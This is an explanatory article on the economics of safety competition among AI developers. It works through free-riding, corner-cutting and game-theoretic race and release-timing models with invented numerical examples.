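# Free-riding and corner-cutting on safety among competing AI developers

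## What free-riding and corner-cutting mean in AI development

A few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, train the general-purpose AI models behind products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. These developers compete for users, revenue and technical advantage. They also spend money and time on keeping their models from causing harm, but much of the benefit goes to the public or to rival developers, who pay nothing for it. Economists expect firms in this position to underspend. Researchers and company executives disagree about how much AI developers underspend on safety. Some expect competition to weaken safety, while others think customers want safe products and reward companies that sell them.

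### Safety work and who gains from it

Safety work is anything a developer spends resources on to reduce harm from its models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey for policymakers, lists more than thirty methods of managing AI risk. Five kinds of safety work matter most for the economics of free-riding and corner-cutting: safety data, testing, safeguards, monitoring and delayed release.

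Safety data are the examples, human judgements and adversarial test results that a developer collects to train a model to avoid harmful behaviour or to test whether it does. Testing includes red-teaming, in which people or automated systems attack a model as a malicious user would and record which attacks succeed. The developer gains from collecting the data and from testing, because it avoids a public failure and its customers get a product that misbehaves less. Rivals can gain too. Bengio and colleagues note that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and may share weaknesses. When one company publishes a flaw, the others therefore learn where to look in their own models.

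Who benefits from a safeguard depends on what it stops. Anthropic runs additional AI models that screen users' prompts and Claude's answers, according to Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*. A client benefits from a filter that keeps Claude from revealing the client's secrets, and will pay for it, but blocking instructions for a bioweapon benefits strangers. Much of the benefit of monitoring also goes to people other than the paying customer. Kahn reports that Anthropic's investigators caught hackers from China using Claude to break into Vietnamese infrastructure networks, and North Koreans relying on it to fraudulently get IT jobs at US companies. The network operators and employers did not have to be Anthropic customers to benefit.

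Delaying a release is the kind of safety work that helps rivals most directly, because it gives them time to catch up. Anthropic put off releasing its most capable model over cybersecurity concerns, a decision that came up in a talk covered by The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility*. A delay like this also benefits anyone whose software the model could have helped to break into.

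In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger the buyer, but also pedestrians and other drivers, who had no say in the purchase. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI counterpart, a system that lets its users make sexual images of people without their consent. The user gets the image and the developer may get a subscription fee, while the person in the picture is harmed.

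### Waiting for a rival and skipping a test

Free-riding means benefiting from what others contribute and so contributing too little oneself. For example, one developer might release a new kind of product while a second waits to see what goes wrong, then enters later with fixes it didn't have to discover. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows in an economic model that firms may delay entry for this reason, so too few enter.

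Corner-cutting means skipping safety work to save money or time when part of the resulting harm falls on others. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), which summarizes work by Askell and colleagues, describes a hypothetical case that fits this definition. A company has a high-performing image recognition model that its engineers have not adequately evaluated in the real world. It fears that a competitor will take the niche, so it releases the model anyway and gambles that limited in-house tests will be enough.

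One reason to distinguish free-riding from corner-cutting is that the free-rider in these examples moves slowly while the corner-cutter moves fast. Another is that they call for different remedies. A fine for damage would discourage the image recognition company from cutting corners, but it would not compensate the developer whose mistakes the late entrant studied for free.

### Two developers and one decision

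A small example with invented numbers illustrates both problems. Two developers are about to release similar models, and each starts with a profit of 10. Each can test thoroughly, at a cost of 3, or briefly, at no cost. A firm that tests briefly gets to market sooner and takes 4 in profit from a rival that tests thoroughly. Each brief test also leads to failures that damage trust in AI products generally, which costs each firm 2, whichever firm ran the test. Outsiders lose another 6 for each brief test.

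If both test thoroughly, each keeps 10 − 3 = 7. If both test briefly, neither takes customers from the other, both suffer the reputational damage twice, and each keeps 10 − 2 − 2 = 6. If only one tests briefly, it keeps 10 + 4 − 2 = 12 and the thorough firm keeps 10 − 3 − 4 − 2 = 1.

| | Firm B tests thoroughly | Firm B tests briefly |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests thoroughly** | A 7, B 7, outsiders 0 | A 1, B 12, outsiders −6 |
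| **Firm A tests briefly** | A 12, B 1, outsiders −6 | A 6, B 6, outsiders −12 |

If firm B tests thoroughly, firm A gets 12 from a brief test and 7 from a thorough one. If B tests briefly, A gets 6 from a brief test and 1 from a thorough one. Brief testing therefore earns A 5 more whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both test briefly and get 6 each, when they could have had 7 each by testing thoroughly. Counting outsiders, the total falls from 14 to 0. This is a race to the bottom, in which each firm lowers its safety because rivals do or will, and all end up worse off than if none had.

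A gains 5 by testing briefly because it saves the 3 that thorough testing costs, is 4 better off in the contest for customers, and loses 2 in reputation. Without the contest for customers, a firm would still gain 1 by testing briefly. This remaining gain comes from free-riding, since a thorough test costs 3 and saves the two firms 4 in total, but only 2 of that goes to the firm that paid for the test.

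If each firm had to pay the 6 that its own brief test costs outsiders, brief testing would yield 12 − 6 = 6 against a thorough rival and 6 − 6 = 0 against a brief one. Thorough testing yields 7 and 1, so it would be the better choice whatever the rival did. The charge must exceed 5 to have this effect. If courts or regulators caught only five careless firms in six and charged each of them 6, the average charge would be 5, and a firm would be indifferent between brief and thorough testing.

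A merger would also change the answer, because a single owner of both firms compares 14 with 12 and tests thoroughly even without a fine. But this depends on how much the owner loses from bad publicity. If each firm lost 1 in reputation from a brief test, instead of the 2 in the example, the merged company would save 3 and lose 2 on each product. It would then test briefly, and outsiders would still lose 6. The merger would end the free-riding between the two firms but not the externality. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, also see risks on both sides in real markets. They write that competitive pressure may lead developers to skimp on safety research, but that a dominant firm has less reason to invest in quality when its customers cannot easily leave, and that monopoly profits may fund more powerful and riskier models sooner.

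Askell and colleagues put the choice in general form. Let *p* be the probability that the rival develops responsibly. Write *a* for a firm's payoff when both are responsible, *b* when it alone is, *c* when only the rival is, and *d* when neither is. Being responsible pays if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

Askell and colleagues draw five ways of encouraging responsible development from this: more trust between companies (a higher *p*), a better shared outcome (*a*), less to lose from being the only careful one (*b*), less to gain from being the only careless one (*c*), and a worse result when everyone is careless (*d*). With the numbers above, the left side is 1 + 6*p* and the right side is 6 + 6*p*, so more trust can never help unless the payoffs also change. Repetition can change them. If the firms meet repeatedly and one careless release ends cooperation for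 good, a firm that cheats gains 5 once and loses 1 in every later round, so a patient firm may not find cheating worthwhile. Askell and colleagues therefore consider their one-off game too pessimistic, if anything.

The analysis simplifies in other ways, which they acknowledge. In reality, companies choose degrees of care, can be careless without meaning to, and cannot always tell whether a rival has kept its word. Their employees also care about more than profit. The analysis assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage, meaning extra market share or profit that a firm keeps because it released before its rivals, but they concede that late entrants often do better. Formal race models, such as the one in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), go further and let market size and resources determine how firms trade speed against safety.

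### Why drug makers do not race like this

Drug makers also gain a great deal from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally compete by skipping trials. Askell and colleagues raise this objection to their own argument. They answer that regulation, liability, self-regulation and market pressure make firms in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. Competition may still push these firms towards the minimum level of safety, but these forces have raised that minimum to a level that regulators and consumers generally accept.

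In the example, a regulator can forbid the brief test or fine the firm that runs it. Liability reduces the 12, and buyers who notice the difference can turn the gain of 4 into a loss. Regulation and liability matter most where buyers cannot judge safety for themselves, as in air travel, where passengers can no more inspect the aviation software than they could a neural network. Governments watch airlines closely and investigate incidents in detail, and OpenAI points out that airlines benefit commercially from this scrutiny.

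Self-regulation has a more mixed record. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the US nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares what it learns. Askell and colleagues report that observers generally rate it above Responsible Care, the chemical industry's equivalent. They suggest this is because the Institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real sanctions.

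AI had little of this in 2019. Customers could not measure how safe a model was, and often its maker could not either. Liability is also limited, because a court cannot collect more than a company owns, so a firm may give too little weight to a disaster whose damages would exceed its assets. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that a few jurisdictions had begun to make some safety practices legally required, but that most practices remained voluntary. They also found it uncertain whether existing liability law suits AI, since harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and responsibility is spread among model developers, application builders and users.

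The explanation is plausible and fits the worked example. Askell and colleagues call it the most plausible one available but do not claim to have proved it. They say in a note that some unidentified factor may hold back other industries, and may hold back AI developers too.

### The case that buyers pay for safety

Market pressure may be stronger than the example assumes. As OpenAI's summary puts it, nobody would pay much for a car without working brakes, and there is good evidence that car buyers also respond to smaller differences in safety. Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, studied new-car registrations in Texas from 2014 to 2019. A US insurers' institute bases its "top safety pick" award on eight tests and changes the required scores from year to year. The same test results can therefore win the award in one year and miss it in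 another, which let Duong and Scott separate the effect of the award from the quality of the car. The award raised demand for a model by about 11%, enough to lift a typical model's market share from 0.6% to 0.66%. Some of that increase comes from advertising, since manufacturers and dealers promote the winners.

Yet the same buyers also choose heavier vehicles for protection, which puts other people at greater risk. In the crash data, an extra 1,000 pounds in the opposing vehicle raised the risk of a death by 31% of the baseline rate. Duong and Scott describe the result as a prisoners' dilemma, in which each driver buys a heavier vehicle to be safe from the others. The two developers' choice has the same structure. So people pay for safety, but mainly for their own. AI customers would probably pay far more readily for a model that keeps their data private than for one that refuses to help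 someone attack a stranger.

Anthropic's leaders dispute that safety conflicts with revenue. Daniela Amodei, its president, told a Stanford audience that "it's actually really good for business to be safe", though she acknowledged a tension over the pace of releases. Kahn found some support for this among customers, citing a Salesforce executive who said that clients in finance and health care had pushed for closer ties with Anthropic because they thought its model was more secure. But Kahn also attributes Anthropic's success with businesses largely to better performance, especially at writing code, which makes it hard to attribute the sales to safety.

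Advertising safety may even backfire. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, recalls that by the 1930s airlines had an unwritten rule against showing mountains, night flying or maintenance in advertisements, because any of these might make people think of a crash. She argues that when Anthropic's chief executive talks about safety, he makes the whole industry look dangerous, including Anthropic. She argues by analogy and gives no sales figures. If she is right, this is a second way in which AI firms share a reputation, and a careful firm cannot easily win customers by being careful.

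The outcome in the example depends on which firm gains the 4. If buyers preferred the thorough firm, so that it took 4 from a careless rival, thorough testing would be better by 3 whatever the other firm did, even without a fine or a regulator. Any shift of more than 1 towards the thorough firm would be enough to make thorough testing the better choice.

### How to tell who is gaining customers

Finding out which way AI customers move requires some measure of market share, and the usual ones count different things.

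- **Daily active users** are the people who open an app on a given day. Someone who asks one question counts the same as someone who works in the app for eight hours, and a person who opens two chatbots counts for both.
- **Downloads** count new installations. They react fast to news, but they do not subtract people who delete the app or never open it again, and an app that most people already have will show few.
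- **Web visits** miss use through apps and through other companies' software.
- **Paying customers**, and the revenue from them, miss everyone on a free plan, who may be most of the public.

Estimates of ChatGPT's market share can differ widely. Hale (2026) reported in June 2026 that its share had fallen below 50% for the first time, although it still had more than a billion monthly users. EconoTimes (2026) reported Graphite's estimate that ChatGPT held more than 81% of web and app sessions across six chatbots that September. The gap is much more likely to reflect differences in what each analyst counted and which rivals they included than a recovery within three months.

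The companies also compare differently on sales to businesses. In late 2025 ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users and Claude only tens of millions. Yet company data from that summer, cited by Kahn, put Anthropic ahead in revenue from selling direct access to its models, by $3.1 billion to $2.9 billion. A survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, gave Anthropic about a third of the business market and OpenAI a quarter. OpenAI disputed the survey's numbers, pointing out that it had more than one million business customers, while Anthropic claimed 300,000 or so.

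Counting a model's users is difficult partly because many people use a model without knowing it, through products that other firms build on it. The design company Figma, for instance, chose Claude to power its Figma Make tool, but counts of visitors to Claude's own website leave out that tool's users. When a product does several jobs, visit counts can instead include people who don't use its chatbot. Vipra and Korinek, comparing chatbots by web visits in July 2023, therefore had to guess at Microsoft's share from the growth in Bing's traffic since the chatbot's launch. Analysts have not solved this problem since. Southern (2026), in *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*, describes a usage report that dropped its comparison of AI search with search engines because the comparison was no longer reliable.

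Shares can also mislead when the whole market is growing. Constantin (2026), in *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*, describes this market as growing and splintering at the same time. An app with 10 million of a market's 20 million daily users might have 12 million of 30 million a year later. Its share would have fallen from 50% to 40% even though it had gained 2 million users. If a scandal had happened in between, a critic could cite the drop in share and the company could cite the gain in users, but neither figure would measure how many people had left because of the scandal.

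## How a race to be first moves resources from safety to speed

The two developers in the worked example could only test thoroughly or briefly. Real developers choose how much care to take, and they would be among the victims of the worst accidents. Models of AI races include both features. In these models, a firm that neglects safety gets ahead of its rivals but makes a disaster more likely, and the disaster would destroy the prize it is racing for. In most of the models, this risk makes firms somewhat careful, but much less careful than they would be if they could act together.

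### The first formal model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of this kind, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions have no effect on the outcome.

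The number *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If *µ* is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains one point in a contest where skill varies by ten points. If *µ* is 0.5, a reckless team can beat a careful team that is far more skilled.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is called enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Companies can have high enmity without hating each other if the winner takes most of the profit. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the model to firms, a firm might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because being first may not be much of an advantage, or because the disaster may threaten an economy that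 the firm depends on.

The simplest case to solve is the one where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning, compared with losing to an equally careful rival, is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is *ε* × *s* × *e*/*µ*. But if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, a disaster is now more likely by *ε*, and this costs it *ε*/*n* on average. The two sides balance when

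*s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody gains by departing alone.

If two teams with *µ* = 1.5 and *e* = 1 both started at complete safety, a team that dropped to 0.97 would raise its chance of winning by two percentage points. That gain is worth about 0.02, more than the added expected loss of 0.015, so the team would drop. At a safety level of 0.75, the gain and loss from another drop of that size are both 0.015, so the teams stop there, with a 25% chance of disaster. Five teams stop at 0.3, with a 70% chance. More rivals make each team less careful because a team's carelessness can cause a disaster only if that team wins, and each team wins less often.

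Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 33% | 30% |
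| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk everywhere in the table. More teams usually increase it, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability, because the weak teams are then the ones that take risks, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. At *µ* = 5 and enmity 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

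Surprisingly, ignorance is always safest in this model, because a leader that can see a rival close behind drops its precautions to stay in front. This counts against developers being more open about their progress, but it depends on the strong assumption that the higher score wins for certain, however small the lead. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, let luck affect who wins. Openness then leads teams that find they are close to cut more corners, and teams that find they are far apart to cut fewer. They find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads nearly settle the race, and is often safer otherwise. They also let the loser's AI do damage, which raises the risk because each side can free-ride on the other's precautions as well as cut corners to win.

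### Dividing a budget

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams have no budgets and trade safety for position. In a working paper from May 2026, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The firms are racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Putting more resources into speed raises a firm's chance of getting there first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. Their main result is that when more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it comes.

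A much simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Each firm splits the same budget between speed and safety. The share it spends on speed is also the probability that its AGI would cause a catastrophe, so a firm that spends 30% on speed would build an AGI with a 30% risk. Each firm's chance of being first is proportional to the square of the share it spends on speed. A firm that builds a safe AGI gains 1, and the others gain nothing. If there is a catastrophe, every firm loses 2, whoever caused it.

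In equilibrium, each of *N* firms spends a share 2(*N* − 1)/(5*N* − 2) of its money on speed, which is 25% with two firms, 33% with four, 35% with five and 37.5% with ten. The share rises with the number of firms for the same reason as with Armstrong and colleagues' teams. Moving money to speed wins customers from every rival, but it adds danger only if the firm turns out to be first. With more firms, both effects shrink, but the added danger shrinks faster.

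With two firms, the winner can expect 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25, so AGI is worth having. With four, the expected value is zero. With five, it is 0.65 × 1 − 0.35 × 2, or about −0.04, so a firm would choose not to build this AGI if it were the only one that could. All five still race because dropping out would leave each of them worse off. A firm that stays out while the other four continue still faces their 35% risk of catastrophe and expects −0.70. A firm that races faces the same risk but also has a one-in-five chance of winning, so it expects −0.57.

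Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a threshold of this sort in their own model. Below a critical market size, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, they race even though they expect a loss. In an account published by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explained that since a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they were in the market, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead treats investment as an option that a firm can exercise now or later, and finds a similar "suicide region" where firms invest as fast as they can at an expected loss. That model also assumes a large prize for the winner and very little for anyone who comes later.

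In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the market is above or below the same critical size. When there are few firms, more money can make the race safer because developers can afford safety as well as speed.

### When one firm slows down

If every firm races because the others do, one firm's restraint might spread. In the earlier example, two firms each spend 25% on speed. If one makes a binding commitment to spend only 15%, its rival's best response is to drop to 19%. The rival then has a 61% chance of winning, so more speed would gain it less than before, and losing would be less dangerous because the other firm's AGI would be safer. The risk of catastrophe falls from 25% to 17%. The committed firm's expected result improves from −0.125 to −0.02, and the rival's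 from −0.125 to 0.15.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach the same conclusion, that a firm can sometimes benefit from a credible commitment to go slower and that its competitors should then slow down too. In the example, the commitment has to be credible because the firm has an interest in breaking it. Once the rival has come down to 19%, the first firm would do best to go back up to 21%. The rival also gains more than the firm that slowed down first, so each would rather free-ride on the other's restraint than go first.

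Other models give a lab less reason to be the first to slow down. In Gan's (2026) *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, several labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. If one lab slows a little, its rivals' response depends on how large the winner's prize is relative to what each lab keeps whether or not it wins. With three labs, the rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times as large and speed up if it is less. When one lab adopts the pace that would be best for all of them together, the others slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less safety than if every lab had adopted that pace.

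In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any moment and see each other's actions. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and danger begins when the leading firm gets ahead of it. In one numerical case, if the rival always races, the leader would earn 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing until the rival catches up and then racing, so it races. But if the leader expects the rival to slow down as well after catching up, slowing down first can begin a permanent truce.

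### When the most reckless player sets the risk

A rival that ignores restraint does even more harm if its product can cause the catastrophe without winning. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models this case. Each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone, even if only one player passes that point. A player who is stricter than the loosest rival therefore lowers its own chance of winning without reducing the risk of catastrophe. All players end up equally loose, and it is always an equilibrium for everyone to choose the loosest possible restrictions.

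There may be better equilibria, and Polborn notes that players who move in turn could settle on the best one. How good it is depends on two things. One is the prize *π*, measured against the loss from a catastrophe, for the player who wants to win most. The other is *α*, which measures how strongly the contest favours the stronger technology. If risk rises evenly as restrictions loosen, the probability of catastrophe in the best equilibrium is

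1 / [1 + *N*²/(*N* − 1) × (1 + *π*/*N*)/(*απ*)],

unless that exceeds the risk from a technology with no restrictions, in which case everyone drops them all. Suppose that even the keenest player values winning at only a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe. With two players and *α* = 3, the risk is 7%. With *α* = 30 it is 42%. The other players could care much less about winning and the result would be the same.

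Polborn illustrates *π* with Arthur Compton, a leader of the US atomic bomb project, who heard in 1942 that a bomb might ignite the oceans. Compton first thought Nazi rule would be better than any chance of ending mankind, which amounts to a *π* of zero. Later he was willing to continue if the risk was below about three in a million.

Here the risk is highest with two players, and with five the risks above fall to 4.5% and 32%. In the 2026 paper, which Polborn co-wrote with two others, more firms make things worse. The results differ because the models treat a losing firm's carelessness differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, and in the budget example, a firm's carelessness does harm only if that firm wins, and its chance of winning falls as rivals join. In Polborn's 2025 model, a careless player brings on the catastrophe whether it wins or not. As others join, the harm to that player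 hardly changes, but a slight edge is less likely to beat them all, so it has less reason to be careless. Whether many competitors are more dangerous than two therefore depends on whether a losing developer's AI can also cause the disaster. That seems likely for present-day models, which many companies sell side by side. But more companies also means more models that could go wrong. When Gan gives every lab's technology its own fixed hazard, each lab may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises in all the cases calculated.

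### If safety does not cost speed

All these results depend on safety and speed competing for a scarce resource. Computing power is the best candidate because, as Gan points out, the same chips can serve customers, train stronger models or do safety research. Time is another. In *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a player can use the most capable version of a technology at once, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more. Even a developer with unlimited money would face this choice.

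Some safety work, however, also improves the product. Armstrong and colleagues' formula can include this effect. If a fraction *b* of the speed lost to safety is regained through better performance, the score becomes *c* − (1 − *b*)*s*, and with no information the teams choose *s* = *µ*/[*e* × *n* × (1 − *b*)]. The two teams that had settled at 0.75 now choose complete safety once *b* reaches 25%. Five teams need *b* to reach 70% to do the same. If *b* is above 1, safety work makes a team faster overall, so the dilemma disappears.

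*b* differs from one kind of safety work to another. It is high for a filter that protects a client's secrets and close to zero for one that blocks bioweapon instructions. If the race models are right, we should expect competing developers to invest heavily in the first filter and little in the second. Total safety spending could then rise while the part that protects third parties fell behind.

Making safety research more productive can also speed up the race. In Gan's scenario, three labs each put half of their computing power into capability research and 5% into safety, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If safety research became a quarter more productive and the labs kept the same pace, the risk would drop to 63%. But the labs respond to the lower risk by going faster, which brings it back up to 66%. Requiring every lab to raise its safety share to 25% has a similar effect. The labs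 take computing power away from customers and put 75% into capability research, and the risk falls only to about 54%. In both cases, the risk falls by less than it would have if the labs had kept the same pace.

### If coming second still pays

Armstrong and colleagues' winner takes everything that enmity puts at stake. Gan makes the advantage of being early adjustable, so that a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the main commercial prize without guaranteeing it. The effect on the race is large:

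| What a one-year lead does to a lab's odds against a rival | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Multiplies them by 1.6 | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Multiplies them by 2.5 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Multiplies them by 6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The race here runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the third row, a lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with a one-in-three chance if all three labs are level. That advantage is far from winner-take-all, but it is enough to produce a reckless race.

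The 75% risk and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the 2.5 because it makes the labs spend the 50% that the calibration assumes. These numbers therefore do not measure how much being first is worth in the actual market. The exercise does show that the result is sensitive to how much a lead matters. When the effect of a lead on the logarithm of the odds is halved, as in the second row, the labs cut their capability research by more than four-fifths.

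The advantage of being first may be smaller than racing firms suppose. Customers can switch to a later model, and Askell and colleagues conceded that late entrants often do better. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is mainly about rival states, argues that the gains from winning may be overestimated. But firms' belief in a large advantage is enough to cause a race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that firms believe being first is enormously valuable, and firms that are wrong about this would run the same risks for a smaller gain. The benefits of being early are easier to study for ordinary product releases than for AGI, and the findings for product releases are mixed.

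### If firms take the shared catastrophe seriously

In models of the race, developers take risks with safety even when they take catastrophe into account. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model get nothing if a disaster occurs, and players in Polborn's model fear a disaster ten times as much as they want to win. They still take the risk, because a developer that is careful while its rivals are not will lose.

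Firms do leave out the harm to others. Gan separates the effect of this omission from that of the contest for the prize. Each of the three labs normally counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates for the industry. If each counted all of it and still competed for the prize, the risk would fall from 75% to 33%. If the labs instead chose one pace together, which also ends the contest, it would fall to 6%. Counting the harm to other labs would therefore reduce the risk considerably without ending the race. Even the 6% figure assumes that the labs consider only their own combined losses, not those of the rest of the public.

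Fear of a shared disaster can restrain firms more when they can observe and respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case where safety research advances at half the top speed of development, and the outcome depends on a measure of how dangerous racing is. Below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain a truce at the safe pace. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and restraint are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other. Above 1, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. Trust therefore matters most when the danger is moderate, because firms that would all prefer restraint can still be stuck racing.

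Secrecy matters in that middle range. If a firm can hide a new model until release, it can build a lead before its rival reacts, and Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint then survives only if the delay is short enough. This is nearly the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams are safest when they know nothing. The case for openness looks stronger for companies that release models every few months, because they can respond to each other, while the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once.

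In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. This is some evidence that these executives take the shared risk into account, but it does not show that any of them would slow down alone. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School of Public Policy that calls for industry-wide rules need not be motivated by the public good, since a rule that binds everyone relieves each firm of the pressure to sacrifice safety.

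Most of the harm that AI products do today does not hurt every developer, as a common disaster would. Nonconsensual sexual images, for example, do little harm to a developer's rivals and may even help them, so fear of a common disaster gives no developer a reason to prevent such images.

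## When to release: going early or letting a rival test the market

The race models above treat safety as something that slows development. But a developer with a finished model must also choose whether to release it now or keep testing while a rival's customers find out whether this kind of product is dangerous. Choi and colleagues model this choice and find distortions in both directions. Free-riding makes firms wait too long, and the desire to secure market share makes them release too early.

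### Two firms, two periods

In the first period, each firm either releases its product or holds it back for beta testing, meaning trials before public release. A firm that held back can release in the second period or stay out for good. Neither firm knows at the start whether its product is safe. With probability *λ*, the product is unsafe and causes a disaster as soon as the firm releases it. The firm then pays for part of the damage and withdraws the product, which ends the harm.

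Three other numbers matter:

- ***β*, the precision of testing.** Tests never condemn a safe product, but they catch an unsafe one only with probability *β*. If *λ* is 57% and *β* is 90%, a clean result lowers the chance that the product is unsafe to 12%.
- ***ρ*, the correlation between the firms' risks.** At 0 the two products are safe or unsafe independently. At 1 they are either both safe or both unsafe, which is plausible if the firms use similar methods. The chance that both are safe is (1 − *λ*)² + *ρλ*(1 − *λ*).
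- ***k*, the first-mover advantage.** A firm that releases alone and proves safe keeps a share *k* of the market, more than half, when its rival arrives.

The following example puts invented numbers into Choi and colleagues' payoffs. A safe product with the whole market earns 100 per period, and an unsafe one costs its maker 100. Firms that share the market split both the profit and the loss. The first mover keeps 80%, tests catch 90% of unsafe products, and *ρ* is 1. If *λ* is 57%, the expected profits are:

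- **Both release at once:** 0.43 × (50 + 50) − 0.57 × 50 = 14.5 each.
- **One releases alone:** 0.43 × (100 + 80) − 0.57 × 100 = 20.4.
- **One waits while its rival releases:** 0.43 × 20 = 8.6. This firm enters only if the rival's product proves safe, so it never pays for a disaster.
- **Both wait:** 0.43 × 50 − 0.57 × 0.1 × 95 = 16.1 each. The 95 is the average loss for a firm whose test missed the danger. It usually loses 100, but only 50 if the rival's test missed it too.

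If the rival waits, a firm earns 20.4 by releasing and 16.1 by waiting. If the rival releases, the firm earns 14.5 by releasing and 8.6 by waiting. This creates a race to the bottom in release timing, in which both firms release and each earns 1.6 less than if both had waited.

### When the product is more likely to be unsafe

Changing only *λ* moves the firms from early release to waiting:

| Chance that the product is unsafe | Both release | One releases alone | One waits while its rival releases | Both wait | What the firms do |
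|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **52%** | 22.0 | 34.4 | 9.6 | 19.1 | Both release, and both gain from it |
| **57%** | 14.5 | 20.4 | 8.6 | 16.1 | Both release, but waiting would pay both more |
| **60%** | 10.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 14.3 | Either both release or both wait |
| **63%** | 5.5 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 12.5 | Both wait |

The changes come at risks of 55.2%, 59.0% and 61.5%. These risks are high because a disaster in the example costs a firm only as much as it earns in one good period. If a disaster cost nine times as much, the changes would come at 12.1%, 13.8% and 15.1%.

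At 60%, a firm whose rival waits earns 12 by releasing and 14.3 by waiting, so neither firm wants to release alone. But if its rival releases, a firm earns 10 by releasing too and 8 by waiting. Each may therefore release only because it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out.

Trust can prevent this kind of race, because at 60% a firm that believes its rival will wait has no reason to release. At 57%, the firm would gain 4.3 by releasing while its rival waited, so a promise to wait would need some penalty for breaking it.

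Releasing together is attractive partly because the firms share the loss. At 60%, a firm that releases alone can expect to lose 20 in the first period, while two firms that release together can expect to lose 10 each. Splitting the loss is reasonable if the loss is compensation to victims, since a firm with half the users probably has about half the victims. But a ruined reputation may hurt a firm just as much when it has only half the market. If each firm lost the full 100, releasing together at 57% would give each −14, so one firm would release and the other would wait.

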